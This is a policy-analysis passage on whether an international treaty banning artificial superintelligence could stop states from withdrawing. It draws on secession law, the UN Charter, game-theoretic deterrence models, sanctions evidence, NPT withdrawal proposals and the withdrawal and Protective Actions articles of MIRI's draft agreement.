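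The Supreme Court did not rule on whether a state could legally secede until 1869, in *Texas v. White*. Texas had owned federal bonds before the Civil War, and its secessionist government sold some of them to pay for supplies. After the war, the state sued the buyers to get the bonds back. Only a state of the Union could bring such a case directly to the Supreme Court, and the buyers argued that Texas had stopped being one. The Court held, by five votes to three, that secession had no legal effect and that Texas had been a state throughout. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that the Union could not be undone "except through revolution, or through consent of the States".

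In 1997 the UN told North Korea that it could leave only with the consent of all the others, which was almost the same rule the Court had applied to Texas. Texas's attempt to leave led to a huge war, while North Korea's led to an exchange of letters. The army had already kept Texas in the Union by force four years before the Court ruled.

A federation also has powers that a treaty organisation lacks. In 1861 the American government taxed people directly, had its own courts, forts and customs houses in every state, and could recruit soldiers who saw themselves as citizens of one nation. The states that stayed in the Union had about 22 million people, against 9 million in the Confederacy, more than a third of whom were enslaved. A treaty organisation has no citizens or army of its own, and each member decides whether to fight.

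Enforcing an AI ban would take less force than the Civil War in one respect, because the enforcers would only have to stop one activity, whereas the federal government had to defeat the Confederate armies and then govern the South. But preventing withdrawal would be harder in another respect, because the Confederacy had no nuclear weapons and no great power fought on its side.

Even federations do not always rely on force to keep members from leaving. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court advised that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority of Quebeckers, answering a clear question, voted to leave.

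### The law on threats and force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. The parties to a no-exit treaty might rely on deterrence and never bomb anything, but a public warning that they will bomb any data centre built outside the treaty is unlawful unless the bombing would be lawful. Without the Security Council's authorisation, they would have to show that the bombing would be self-defence.

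Lawyers have argued about self-defence before an attack since at least 1837, when British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers think the UN Charter abolished even this narrow right, so a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept force against an imminent attack. A UN panel of senior figures took that view in 2004, and said a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council.

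The United States claimed more in its 2002 National Security Strategy, arguing that hidden weapons and terrorism had changed what "imminent" should mean. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a moderate version for terrorist attacks. He would also consider how much harm the attack might do and whether there would be another chance to stop it. The enforcers of an AI ban would rely heavily on that last point, since they might have no chance to act once training had finished.

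State practice gives them limited support. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, a party to the NPT, and argued that it was acting in self-defence against a future bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The Council has not condemned the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, but the United States took part in those strikes and has a veto, so the lack of condemnation is weak evidence about the law.

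An AI ban would also face a difficulty that nuclear cases do not, because a government that trained ASI might not intend to attack anyone. International law lets states in grave and imminent danger plead necessity, but that plea cannot excuse aggressive force. MIRI's draft nevertheless describes its Protective Actions as self-defence.

The parties could try to solve the problem by consenting to force when they join. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organisation intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to send it without the government's consent. Burundi refused to admit the troops, and the next month African leaders dropped the plan. Lawyers dispute whether a government can give irrevocable consent to force years ahead. If it can withdraw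 its consent, the clause fails when the parties need it. The UN Charter's rules also override any conflicting treaty.

States that never join are harder to bind, because under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention a treaty can impose a duty on an outsider only if the outsider accepts it in writing. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice likewise held that the only rules limiting a sovereign state's armaments are those the state has accepted. The parties to an AI ban could still refuse to sell chips to a non-party, since states are usually free to choose their trading partners.

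Threatening an outsider until it joins would not solve the problem either. Under Article 52 of the convention, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, so a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed under Russell's threat would be void. The article does not cover economic pressure. At the conference that adopted the convention, 19 developing countries proposed extending the rule to economic and political pressure, but the delegates settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state's consent to an AI ban may therefore be valid if it joined because of sanctions, but not if it joined because of a threat to bomb it.

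### Whether custom could bind states without a treaty

International law also includes customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. On the usual view, states cannot withdraw from customary law. Bradley and Gulati (2011) find this puzzling in *Customary International Law and Withdrawal Rights in an Age of Treaties*, because states can often withdraw from treaties, which require their express consent, but not from custom, which can bind them without their agreement.

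Bradley and Gulati found little defence of the usual view in the literature, and they suspect that it developed partly so that Western powers could hold newer states to rules those states had not helped to make. Anthea Roberts replies that custom provides a minimum set of duties, which allows treaties to be more flexible. Even Bradley and Gulati accept that a ban on exit makes most sense for rules that stop states from harming others. A rule against building ASI would be a good example. If it became customary law, a state that left the treaty would still be bound by it, and premise 1 would fail as a matter of law.

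Such a customary rule would be difficult to establish. When parties to a treaty obey it, their conduct is weak evidence of custom because they may only be complying with the treaty. The International Court of Justice has also looked for support from the states that a new rule affects most, which for AI include the United States and China. In a discouraging precedent, the court found in 1996, half a century after Hiroshima, that there was no general customary ban on using nuclear weapons, partly because several governments still relied on nuclear deterrence.

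A state can also escape a customary rule by objecting while the rule is forming and continuing to object. The five permanent members of the Security Council did this in 2018, when they announced that the new treaty banning nuclear weapons did not bind them or help to create custom. Any government that wanted to keep the option of building ASI could easily make a similar statement, and custom would then bind mainly the states that did not want to build it.

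Even a settled customary rule would only make a state's exit legally ineffective. Customary law has no inspectors, and Bradley and Gulati think states already regularly leave customary rules without saying so, by hiding violations or disputing what the rules require.

### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 is false as a general claim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids withdrawal, and its members have never needed force to maintain this rule. The rule kept the Netherlands in the covenant and briefly brought North Korea back to the Human Rights Committee.

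A narrower version of the argument holds. If a state is determined to build ASI and will accept any penalty short of force, the other parties can stop it only by force or by making sure that it lacks the means. This is close to true by definition, but it matters because premise 2 implies that one such state might be enough to defeat the ban. However, the parties would face the same choice about a determined state that had left lawfully or had never joined, so the prohibition on leaving does not create the need for force.

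Force is also unrealistic against the United States and China, so for those two countries a ban has to depend mainly on their wanting to stay in it.

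## Whether staying can be made the better choice without force

One possible exception to premise 4 is a self-enforcing ban, which no member wants to leave. Such a ban could allow withdrawal without being leaky.

### How a treaty can enforce itself

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. Each member must therefore do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. The others must also find it worthwhile to respond that way once a member has left. In Barrett's models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

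Once a state withdraws from a treaty, it soon has no duties left to break. This makes penalties for breach pointless unless something also deters withdrawal, as Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. The largest violation worth worrying about is a member behaving exactly as it would outside the treaty, so a penalty large enough to keep states from leaving is also large enough to keep them from cheating. The drafters of an AI ban should therefore design the response to withdrawal first.

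Large penalties are hard to make credible because punishing another country usually hurts the punisher too. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because that is also where countries are most tempted to leave the work to others.

Barrett's main example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans trade in these chemicals between parties and non-parties, and a fund paid for by rich countries covers poor countries' costs. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why the trade ban was credible. Without it, production would have moved to non-parties and undone the parties' efforts, so the parties had their own reason to enforce it. They never had to, since hints of trade restrictions were enough when Russia threatened not to comply.

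The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such threat behind it. The United States stayed out, and by 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period or refuse to take part. Canada left the protocol in 2012.

Parties to an AI ban could refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting substances. The sellers would lose revenue, but they would also keep a dangerous technology from a possible defector, so other governments would have reason to believe the threat. The threat would work best against states that have to import their chips.

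### Why stricter treaties need larger penalties

States comply with most treaties, and few treaties punish violations. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, infer that enforcement matters little. They attribute most violations to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social change, and prefer consultation and technical help to punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to sign, and may comply so well because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and switches to easier music. It may make no more mistakes than before, but that does not prove rehearsals are useless. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state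 would have done without it.

They illustrate the effect of a treaty's depth with two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5% would hold if any violation brought two periods of renewed high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat never to cooperate again could support a cut of only about 37%.

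Arms control fits this pattern fairly well. The SALT II agreement of 1979 needed little enforcement, but it let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its members, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and was legally free of the limits two years later.

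The START agreement of 1991 is a possible exception, since it cut long-range nuclear delivery systems by about 30% with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues doubt that the cut was as deep as it looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and its successor would probably not have continued the arms race. They also concede that new ideas and changes in prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement has.

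An AI ban would be extremely deep by this standard, because without one the United States and China would almost certainly keep building more capable systems. Downs and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, admitting only states that will seldom want to defect. This would not help an AI ban, because the excluded states could build ASI.

### When the threat of future retaliation is enough

States that deal with each other year after year can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose that a member of a treaty faces the same choice every year. Four quantities determine what it should do:

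- c is its payoff in each year that everyone stays.
- d is its payoff in the year it defects, while the others still comply.
- p is its payoff in each later year, after the others have stopped cooperating.
- β, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of payoff a year from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a patient government that expects the relationship to last.

Defecting is tempting at first and costly later, so d is larger than c, and c is larger than p. Staying forever is worth

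c + βc + β²c + … = c/(1 − β).

Defecting now is worth

d + βp + β²p + … = d + βp/(1 − β).

Multiplying both by (1 − β) shows that staying is at least as good when c ≥ (1 − β)d + βp, which rearranges to

β ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from the year of defection to the years of punishment.

Suppose a state receives 3 in each period it stays in the treaty (c), 5 in the period it defects (d) and 1 in each period after that (p). It should stay if its discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 30 and defecting only 14. At 0.4, staying is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so an impatient government would defect. The objection about depth applies here too, because if the treaty forbids something much more valuable, so that d rises to 21, the required discount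 factor rises to 0.9.

Game theorists have proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any bargain by threatening to punish defection. Barrett warns that the proof assumes they never renegotiate. After a defection, the other members may prefer to forgive the defector and resume cooperating, and a state that expects forgiveness has little to fear from defecting. With three or more countries, full cooperation may be impossible under any treaty that survives renegotiation.

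ASI creates a more basic problem, because the years of punishment may never come. A state that built ASI and controlled it might be too powerful to punish. If it received 4 a year afterwards instead of 1, the required discount factor would be (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, which is impossible because a discount factor can't exceed 1. If the state lost control of its ASI, there might be nobody left to punish it. In both cases, only consequences that arrive before it finishes building ASI can deter the state.

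Gan models deterrence under this restriction. Two countries have agreed to pause AI development, and each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0 from the resulting race. If the chance of timely discovery is x, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0x + 3.2(1 − x). This is less than the 2.5 from complying when x exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

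The result is encouraging because a one-in-three chance of discovery deters cheating, even though the only penalty is a resumed race. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which would be intolerable to supporters of a ban who think one ASI could kill everyone. The agreement also becomes more expensive to monitor as computing power accumulates. With Gan's invented payoffs, both countries find the agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

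The threat to resume racing also stops being credible when a race is dangerous enough. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The compliant country would rather keep waiting than join in, so its rival can cheat without fear of a response. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The governments that most fear ASI are therefore least able to rely on this peaceful deterrent and would need some other penalty.

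### How optimism sets the size of the penalty

Since one successful departure could end the game, a single choice is a better model than a repeated one. Suppose a government values staying in the ban at 0, building ASI successfully at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Let q be its own estimate of the chance of success. Leaving is worth

100q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,100q − 1,000.

This is positive when q is above 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909. A penalty keeps the government in the treaty if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from leaving. If the government thinks it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty must be more than twice that gain.

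| Government's estimate of success (q) | Expected gain from leaving | A certain penalty must exceed | A penalty with a 50% chance must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −120 | No penalty needed | No penalty needed |
| 0.90 | −10 | No penalty needed | No penalty needed |
| 0.95 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 89 | 178 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why disagreement matters. A government that puts the chance of success at 0.80 would stay even if there were no penalty for leaving, while one that puts it at 0.99 would leave despite any expected penalty below 89. The pressure needed to preserve the ban therefore depends on how much more optimistic the most optimistic capable government is than the others. A government that puts the chance at 0.50 expects to lose 500 from a rival's attempt through the risk of catastrophe alone, so it would do a great deal to stop a project that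 the most optimistic government considers almost safe.

The highest estimate tends to rise with the number of capable governments. Suppose their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve around 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.08. With two capable governments, the higher estimate is about 0.85 on average, which is too low to make leaving attractive. With ten, the highest is about 0.92 on average, and the government with that estimate would leave.

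Several writers have argued on similar grounds that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the common view. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable, because each side then prefers to pause if it is sure the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this situation a trust dilemma. A mutual race can be stable too, so the two sides still need a way to reassure each other.

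*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in capability. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, the formulas imply that two equally matched states will each pause if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state far behind has more to gain from cutting corners, and pauses only if a catastrophe is at least 4.2 times as bad. A leader may therefore pause while the laggard races. A state will pause while an equally matched rival races only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad.

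These thresholds are too favourable to an indefinite ban, because each state in the model still has a chance of reaching ASI safely under a pause. If a state gains nothing by staying, as in the one-choice illustration, a 15% risk of catastrophe deters it from leaving only when catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as success is good.

Models of the race also tend to give both sides the same beliefs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries are more likely to accelerate when the perceived benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, but it assumes that everyone perceives these the same way. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. These models omit the hard case for a ban, in which most governments see ASI as deadly and one does not.

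### Benefits and security guarantees

If a state would lose a benefit by leaving the treaty, that loss works like a penalty of the same size. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no chip industry might value reliable access to medical and scientific AI more than a small chance of building ASI on its own. A government that expected to build something far better would value that access much less, and other members could not easily cut the main suppliers off from their own products.

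Barrett finds that payments alone barely increase the cooperation a treaty can sustain. The Montreal Protocol's fund made joining attractive to poor countries, but something still had to make rich countries pay into it. An AI ban would have the same problem if its benefits depended on annual contributions from the United States and China.

Members could also promise to share the gains from any ASI they later agreed to build. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the loser of the race gets 30% of the value of winning instead of nothing, the ratio needed for equally matched states to pause together falls from 1.6 to 0.8. But this assumes that the winner keeps its promise, and nobody could force a state that already controlled ASI to do so.

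Security guarantees are aimed at governments that would build ASI out of fear. NATO's protection, which included troops in West Germany, probably helped keep West Germany and Italy in the NPT. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for weaker assurances, signed by Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, which did not commit anyone to fight for it. Russia invaded twenty years later.

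A guarantee against ASI would be harder still to honour. If ASI is as powerful as the ban's supporters fear, no ally could protect a country once a rival had it. The guarantor would have to promise to stop the rival's project before it succeeded, possibly by force. Such a guarantee might keep the protected state in the ban peacefully, but it would rely on force indirectly, as premise 4 claims the alternatives do.

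### How well sanctions work

In the best-known count of economic sanctions, the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 episodes since 1914 to be at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy, and about 30% for larger aims such as weakening a country's military. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of their list and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes, partly because force or the threat of it had decided many of the others.

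These counts probably understate what threats of sanctions can do, because they leave out threats that worked before any sanction was imposed, as with Montreal's trade ban. But the cases where sanctions were imposed are more like that of a state determined to defect. North Korea endured years of sanctions and kept its bomb. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but those limits let it keep a civilian programme, so it did not have to give up everything it wanted.

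Sanctions work best when officials can easily detect and punish violations. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but operators widely ignored it. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. According to research cited by Downs and colleagues, compliance became almost perfect. Under an AI ban, inspecting chip shipments would be more like checking for ballast tanks than trying to detect forbidden research would be.

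Harsher sanctions do not make up for weak resolve. Barrett warns that harsh trade restrictions can start a trade war if the target considers them unfair. Sanctions are also slow, so they help only if breakout takes years. A government that expects to have ASI within a year may reasonably think it can outlast them.

### Persuasion and verification

Changing how a government judges the risk can be as effective as a huge penalty in keeping it in the treaty. In the one-choice illustration, lowering its estimate of success from 0.99 to 0.90 turns a gain of 89 from leaving into a loss of 10. A government that still put the chance of success at 99% would also stay if it came to see catastrophe as 100 times as bad as success was good, instead of ten times.

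Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are already moving in this direction. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gained more than 30,000 signatures, and to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. By May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. But these steps are weak evidence that governments would accept a ban. The declaration was what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement, since it required little of the countries that signed it and did not commit anyone to stop building advanced AI.

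Persuasion may also wear off. A ban is meant to give researchers time to learn how to control ASI, and if they make progress, every government's estimate of the chance of success should rise. The most optimistic government will reach its threshold first, perhaps long before the others agree that ASI is safe. In Gan's model, by contrast, a verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. But Gan assumes that the research makes only continued cooperation safer, when a defector would probably keep what it had learned.

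Verification helps with a different motive for leaving, the fear that a rival is secretly ahead. A government that would pause if others did needs evidence that they are pausing. But information alone is not enough. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about.

The form of the agreement affects how quickly a state can respond to cheating. If compliance rests on a promise that either side can abandon, a victim of cheating can restart development immediately. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contrasts this with rules built into the chips. A state that had secretly prepared a way around those rules could gain a lead while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own chips.

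Verification does little to stop a government from leaving out of ambition. A government that believes it has a 99% chance of success will want to leave even if inspectors prove that every other country is complying.

### Whether this could hold the United States or China

Trade pressure can make a great power change its policy when little is at stake. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett notes that the United States never considered leaving the WTO during the dispute.

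Steel tariffs were worth a few votes and some jobs, whereas ASI might decide which country dominates the world. China and the United States could badly damage each other's economies, but it is hard to see a trade penalty costing either country 89% of what an optimistic government thinks ASI is worth. Smaller countries could add little pressure, and many depend on one of the two for trade or protection.

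The main peaceful restraint on each country is therefore the other's ability to resume development. Having only two leading powers helps, because Barrett's problem of renegotiation arises with three or more. In Gan's model, however, a close match between the two can prevent an agreement. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind, it can catch up too quickly for an agreement to start at the assumed cost of monitoring, though one becomes possible at half that cost. Cheaper inspection could therefore make a deal possible, provided that both governments already consider a race worse than a pause.

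If the United States or China does not believe that ASI is too dangerous to build, neither incentives nor inspections are likely to keep it in the treaty. Beliefs also change with governments. A twenty-year ban would span about five American presidential terms. If each term had an independent 10% chance of bringing in a president who thought ASI safe enough to build, the chance of at least one such president would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. China changes leaders less often, but its leader can also change his mind.

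## Withdrawal on condition of giving up the hardware

The other possible exception to premise 4 is conditional withdrawal, in which a state would have to give up its AI chips and chip-making machines before leaving the ban. Diplomats have discussed similar conditions for nuclear equipment since North Korea left the NPT, and MIRI's draft applies the idea to AI.

### The gap in the nuclear rules

IAEA inspections normally end when a state leaves the NPT, because the standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state's membership. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections from 1999 to 2005, calls this one of the agreement's greatest weaknesses in *Strengthening the Non-proliferation Regime* (2008). A state can acquire a nuclear plant as a member, leave with three months' notice and then use the plant to make bomb material without violating any treaty.

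An older type of inspection agreement avoids this problem. It covers particular facilities and continues after a state leaves the NPT. It ends only when the state has handed over the equipment and material, or when these can no longer be used for nuclear work.

In *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a paper for that year's review conference, the European Union accepted that states have a sovereign right to leave but proposed settling the consequences in advance. All of a departing state's peaceful nuclear equipment would stay under inspection, and the state could not use it for weapons. The state would also have to stop using any equipment from abroad, and the IAEA would oversee its dismantling or its return to the supplier. Preparations would begin as soon as the state gave notice.

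A rule about imported equipment would cover most countries under an AI ban, because few make their own AI chips. It would be weakest against the two leaders in AI, China and the United States. China is developing its own chip industry, and the United States relies heavily on chips made in Taiwan, but Taiwan could hardly demand them back.

### A standing order from the Security Council

Goldschmidt thought any attempt to amend the NPT would fail, so he turned to the UN Security Council. North Korea had shown him the weakness of deciding each case separately. The IAEA's board declared North Korea in non-compliance every year for ten years, and no further penalties followed.

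Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, therefore proposed a binding resolution that the Council would adopt before anyone knew which state it would affect. If the IAEA found a state in non-compliance, three things would follow automatically:

- The agency would gain wider powers of inspection.
- The state would have sixty days to accept the older, lasting type of inspection agreement for all its nuclear facilities.
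- The state would lose the right to enrich uranium or do similar sensitive work for ten years, and the Council could extend this period.

*Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (2007) proposes a second resolution to deal with withdrawal. If a state left the NPT after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance, its withdrawal would count as a threat to international peace. The state would have to give up the materials and equipment it had received as a member.

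The Council had already made a general law of this kind in 2004, when Resolution 1540 ordered every state to adopt controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so there is a precedent to cite to governments that might object that the Council is not a legislature. Another objection was that the five permanent members would never give up their vetoes. Goldschmidt answered that they would keep them over any measure against a particular state, and that his resolutions would only make the Council consider the case without delay.

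The Council would have decided in advance that the withdrawal threatened peace. But if the state refused to give up its hardware, the members would still have to agree on sanctions or force, and a single ally of that state on the Council could block either.

The proposal also did not cover states that obeyed the rules until they left. Goldschmidt excluded them because he did not want to penalise members in good standing. An AI ban could not make this exception, since even a law-abiding member might leave to build ASI.

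### What governments adopted

Governments have adopted only weak versions of these ideas. In September 2009 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1887, which urged suppliers to sell nuclear equipment only if the buyer agreed that inspections of that equipment would continue after the buyer's agreement with the IAEA ended. *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole* (Goldschmidt, 2015) points out that the resolution is not legally binding and does not cover equipment that a state makes itself.

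The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, went somewhat further in 2013. Under its guidelines, members should not export enrichment or reprocessing plants unless the buyer accepts "safeguards in perpetuity". Officials from several member countries told Goldschmidt they planned to have the buyer promise to sign a lasting inspection agreement if its normal one ended, and to let the supplier demand its equipment back if the buyer broke that promise.

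Goldschmidt thinks this plan puts the steps in the wrong order. A government that has just left the NPT and expelled the inspectors is unlikely to sign a new inspection agreement or send back its equipment. He would have the buyer sign the agreement before any equipment is delivered. The same reasoning applies to AI chips, because a state has little reason to cooperate once it has decided to leave.

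Some people doubt that a state willing to leave the NPT would respect any other agreement. Goldschmidt replies that withdrawal is legal and that a departing state may want to stay within the law. A lasting agreement would force it either to break a treaty openly or to build new plants from nothing, which would give other countries more time to respond. This argument works well for a cautious government, but North Korea ignored its legal obligations when they got in its way.

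Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, sponsored *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a joint paper for that year's NPT Review Conference. Its text was milder than the EU's. Under its proposals, suppliers "could" arrange for a withdrawing state to return or dismantle imported equipment, and the state would have to do so only if the supplier asked. The conference ended without an agreed document, so the parties adopted none of them.

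The 2026 review conference was also due to discuss withdrawal, according to the United Nations (2026). Its president produced four versions of a final document without reaching agreement. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) still called for automatic penalties that would apply equally to every country. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, writes that the failure to act has "certainly not been due to a lack of ideas".

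No state has yet left the NPT under such conditions, so their effect is unknown. The great powers agreed on the principle but did not make it binding, even though none of them expected to be the departing state. Under an AI ban, the United States and China would have to accept the conditions for themselves.

### Placing plants so that a seizure gives warning

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed a different way to make withdrawal less dangerous. An international authority would own the nuclear plants and spread them among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would be alerted and would still have the plants on theirs.

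The group doubted that inspectors could police government-owned plants, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes and inspectors would have to guess the government's intentions. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any national plant would be a sign of danger, whatever its stated purpose. The group also hoped to alter the fuel in the less dangerous plants so that a state that seized it would need time to make it usable in bombs. Experts later found this hope too optimistic.

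An AI ban could use the same kind of signal. If a state that has withdrawn is forbidden to own large groups of AI chips, the other members only have to find the chips and need not prove what the state is doing with them.

However, the arrangement would give less warning for AI than for atomic energy. In 1946, a state that seized a plant would still have had to turn the material into bombs, whereas a state that seized a working data centre could start a banned training run within days. The other countries' response would also be worse, because instead of building their own bombs they might race to build ASI, which the ban exists to prevent.

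### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins with an ordinary supreme-interests clause. A departing party must give twelve months' notice to the agreement's technical body but does not have to say which extraordinary events it relies on.

During those twelve months, the departing state must help the technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. It can send this hardware abroad, to a place the Council approves, or make it permanently unusable.

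Other articles make this easier to check. Each party keeps a register of its large chip clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and updates it every 90 days. The technical body approves every transfer and certifies the destruction of chips. Inspectors would therefore begin with a list of what the state had to remove.

A country with five million H100s would still have to ship or destroy about 13,700 a day for a year. At the draft's price of roughly $31,000 a chip, they would have cost about $156 billion. The article does not mention compensation, though buying the chips might be cheaper for the other members than fighting over them.

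Chip-making countries would have to give up the most to leave. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. If South Korea left, it would have to dismantle much of one of its largest industries. A country with no large data centres or chip factories would have almost nothing to give up.

After leaving, a state would struggle to replace its hardware, because members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chip-making equipment. It could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, unless members forbade that too, and it would keep its researchers. The article does not mention copies of AI models, which are easy to hide and could give a later project a head start.

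Scher and colleagues say that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. The closest parallel is the EU's plan to dismantle or return imported nuclear equipment, which governments never adopted. The MIRI draft supplements the conditions with another article that lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, partly so that no member can stockpile enough to reach ASI sooner after withdrawing.

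### When the draft allows force

Article XV ends with a warning that a state that has left may still face the Protective Actions described in Article XII. Any party may take these actions without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The target may be a member or a non-member.

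Except in an emergency, it must try other measures first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The draft prohibits permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation.

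The party must also publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or once the party itself decides that the threat has passed. Afterwards the Council reviews the action and can call for sanctions against the party if it finds the action unjustified.

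Members promise not to retaliate for a Protective Action that meets these requirements. The danger of war is greatest with a state that has left the agreement, and the promise no longer binds that state. It could treat an air strike as an armed attack and fire back. The promise could still keep other members from joining the conflict on that state's side.

The version in *Article XII* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is nearly identical, but its Council must also report its review to a conference of all the parties. This gives smaller states a way to criticise an attack by a great power.

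Scher and colleagues say that the draft could have left the possibility of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They state it openly because they think deterrence is essential and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing the rules down also allowed them to set limits on the use of force. Open rules should reduce the chance that a departing state misjudges what the others will do. But a hesitant government can also see from them, before it joins, that other members may one day claim a right to bomb it.

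### Shutdown switches, licences and foreign data centres

The conditions in Article XV depend on the departing state's cooperation after it has decided to leave, which is the weakness Goldschmidt saw in the nuclear suppliers' plan. Scher and colleagues mention three stronger devices, which members would install before anyone wanted to leave. They left these out of the withdrawal article, preferring what they call minimal deterrence.

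| Device | What happens when a state leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual shutdown switches | The United States or China permanently disables the other's chips | Either could use the switch in an unrelated crisis |
| Licences that several countries must renew | The others stop renewing, and the chips stop working | The state may find a way around the lock |
| Data centres in third countries | The host confiscates or destroys the chips | The owner may threaten or invade the host |

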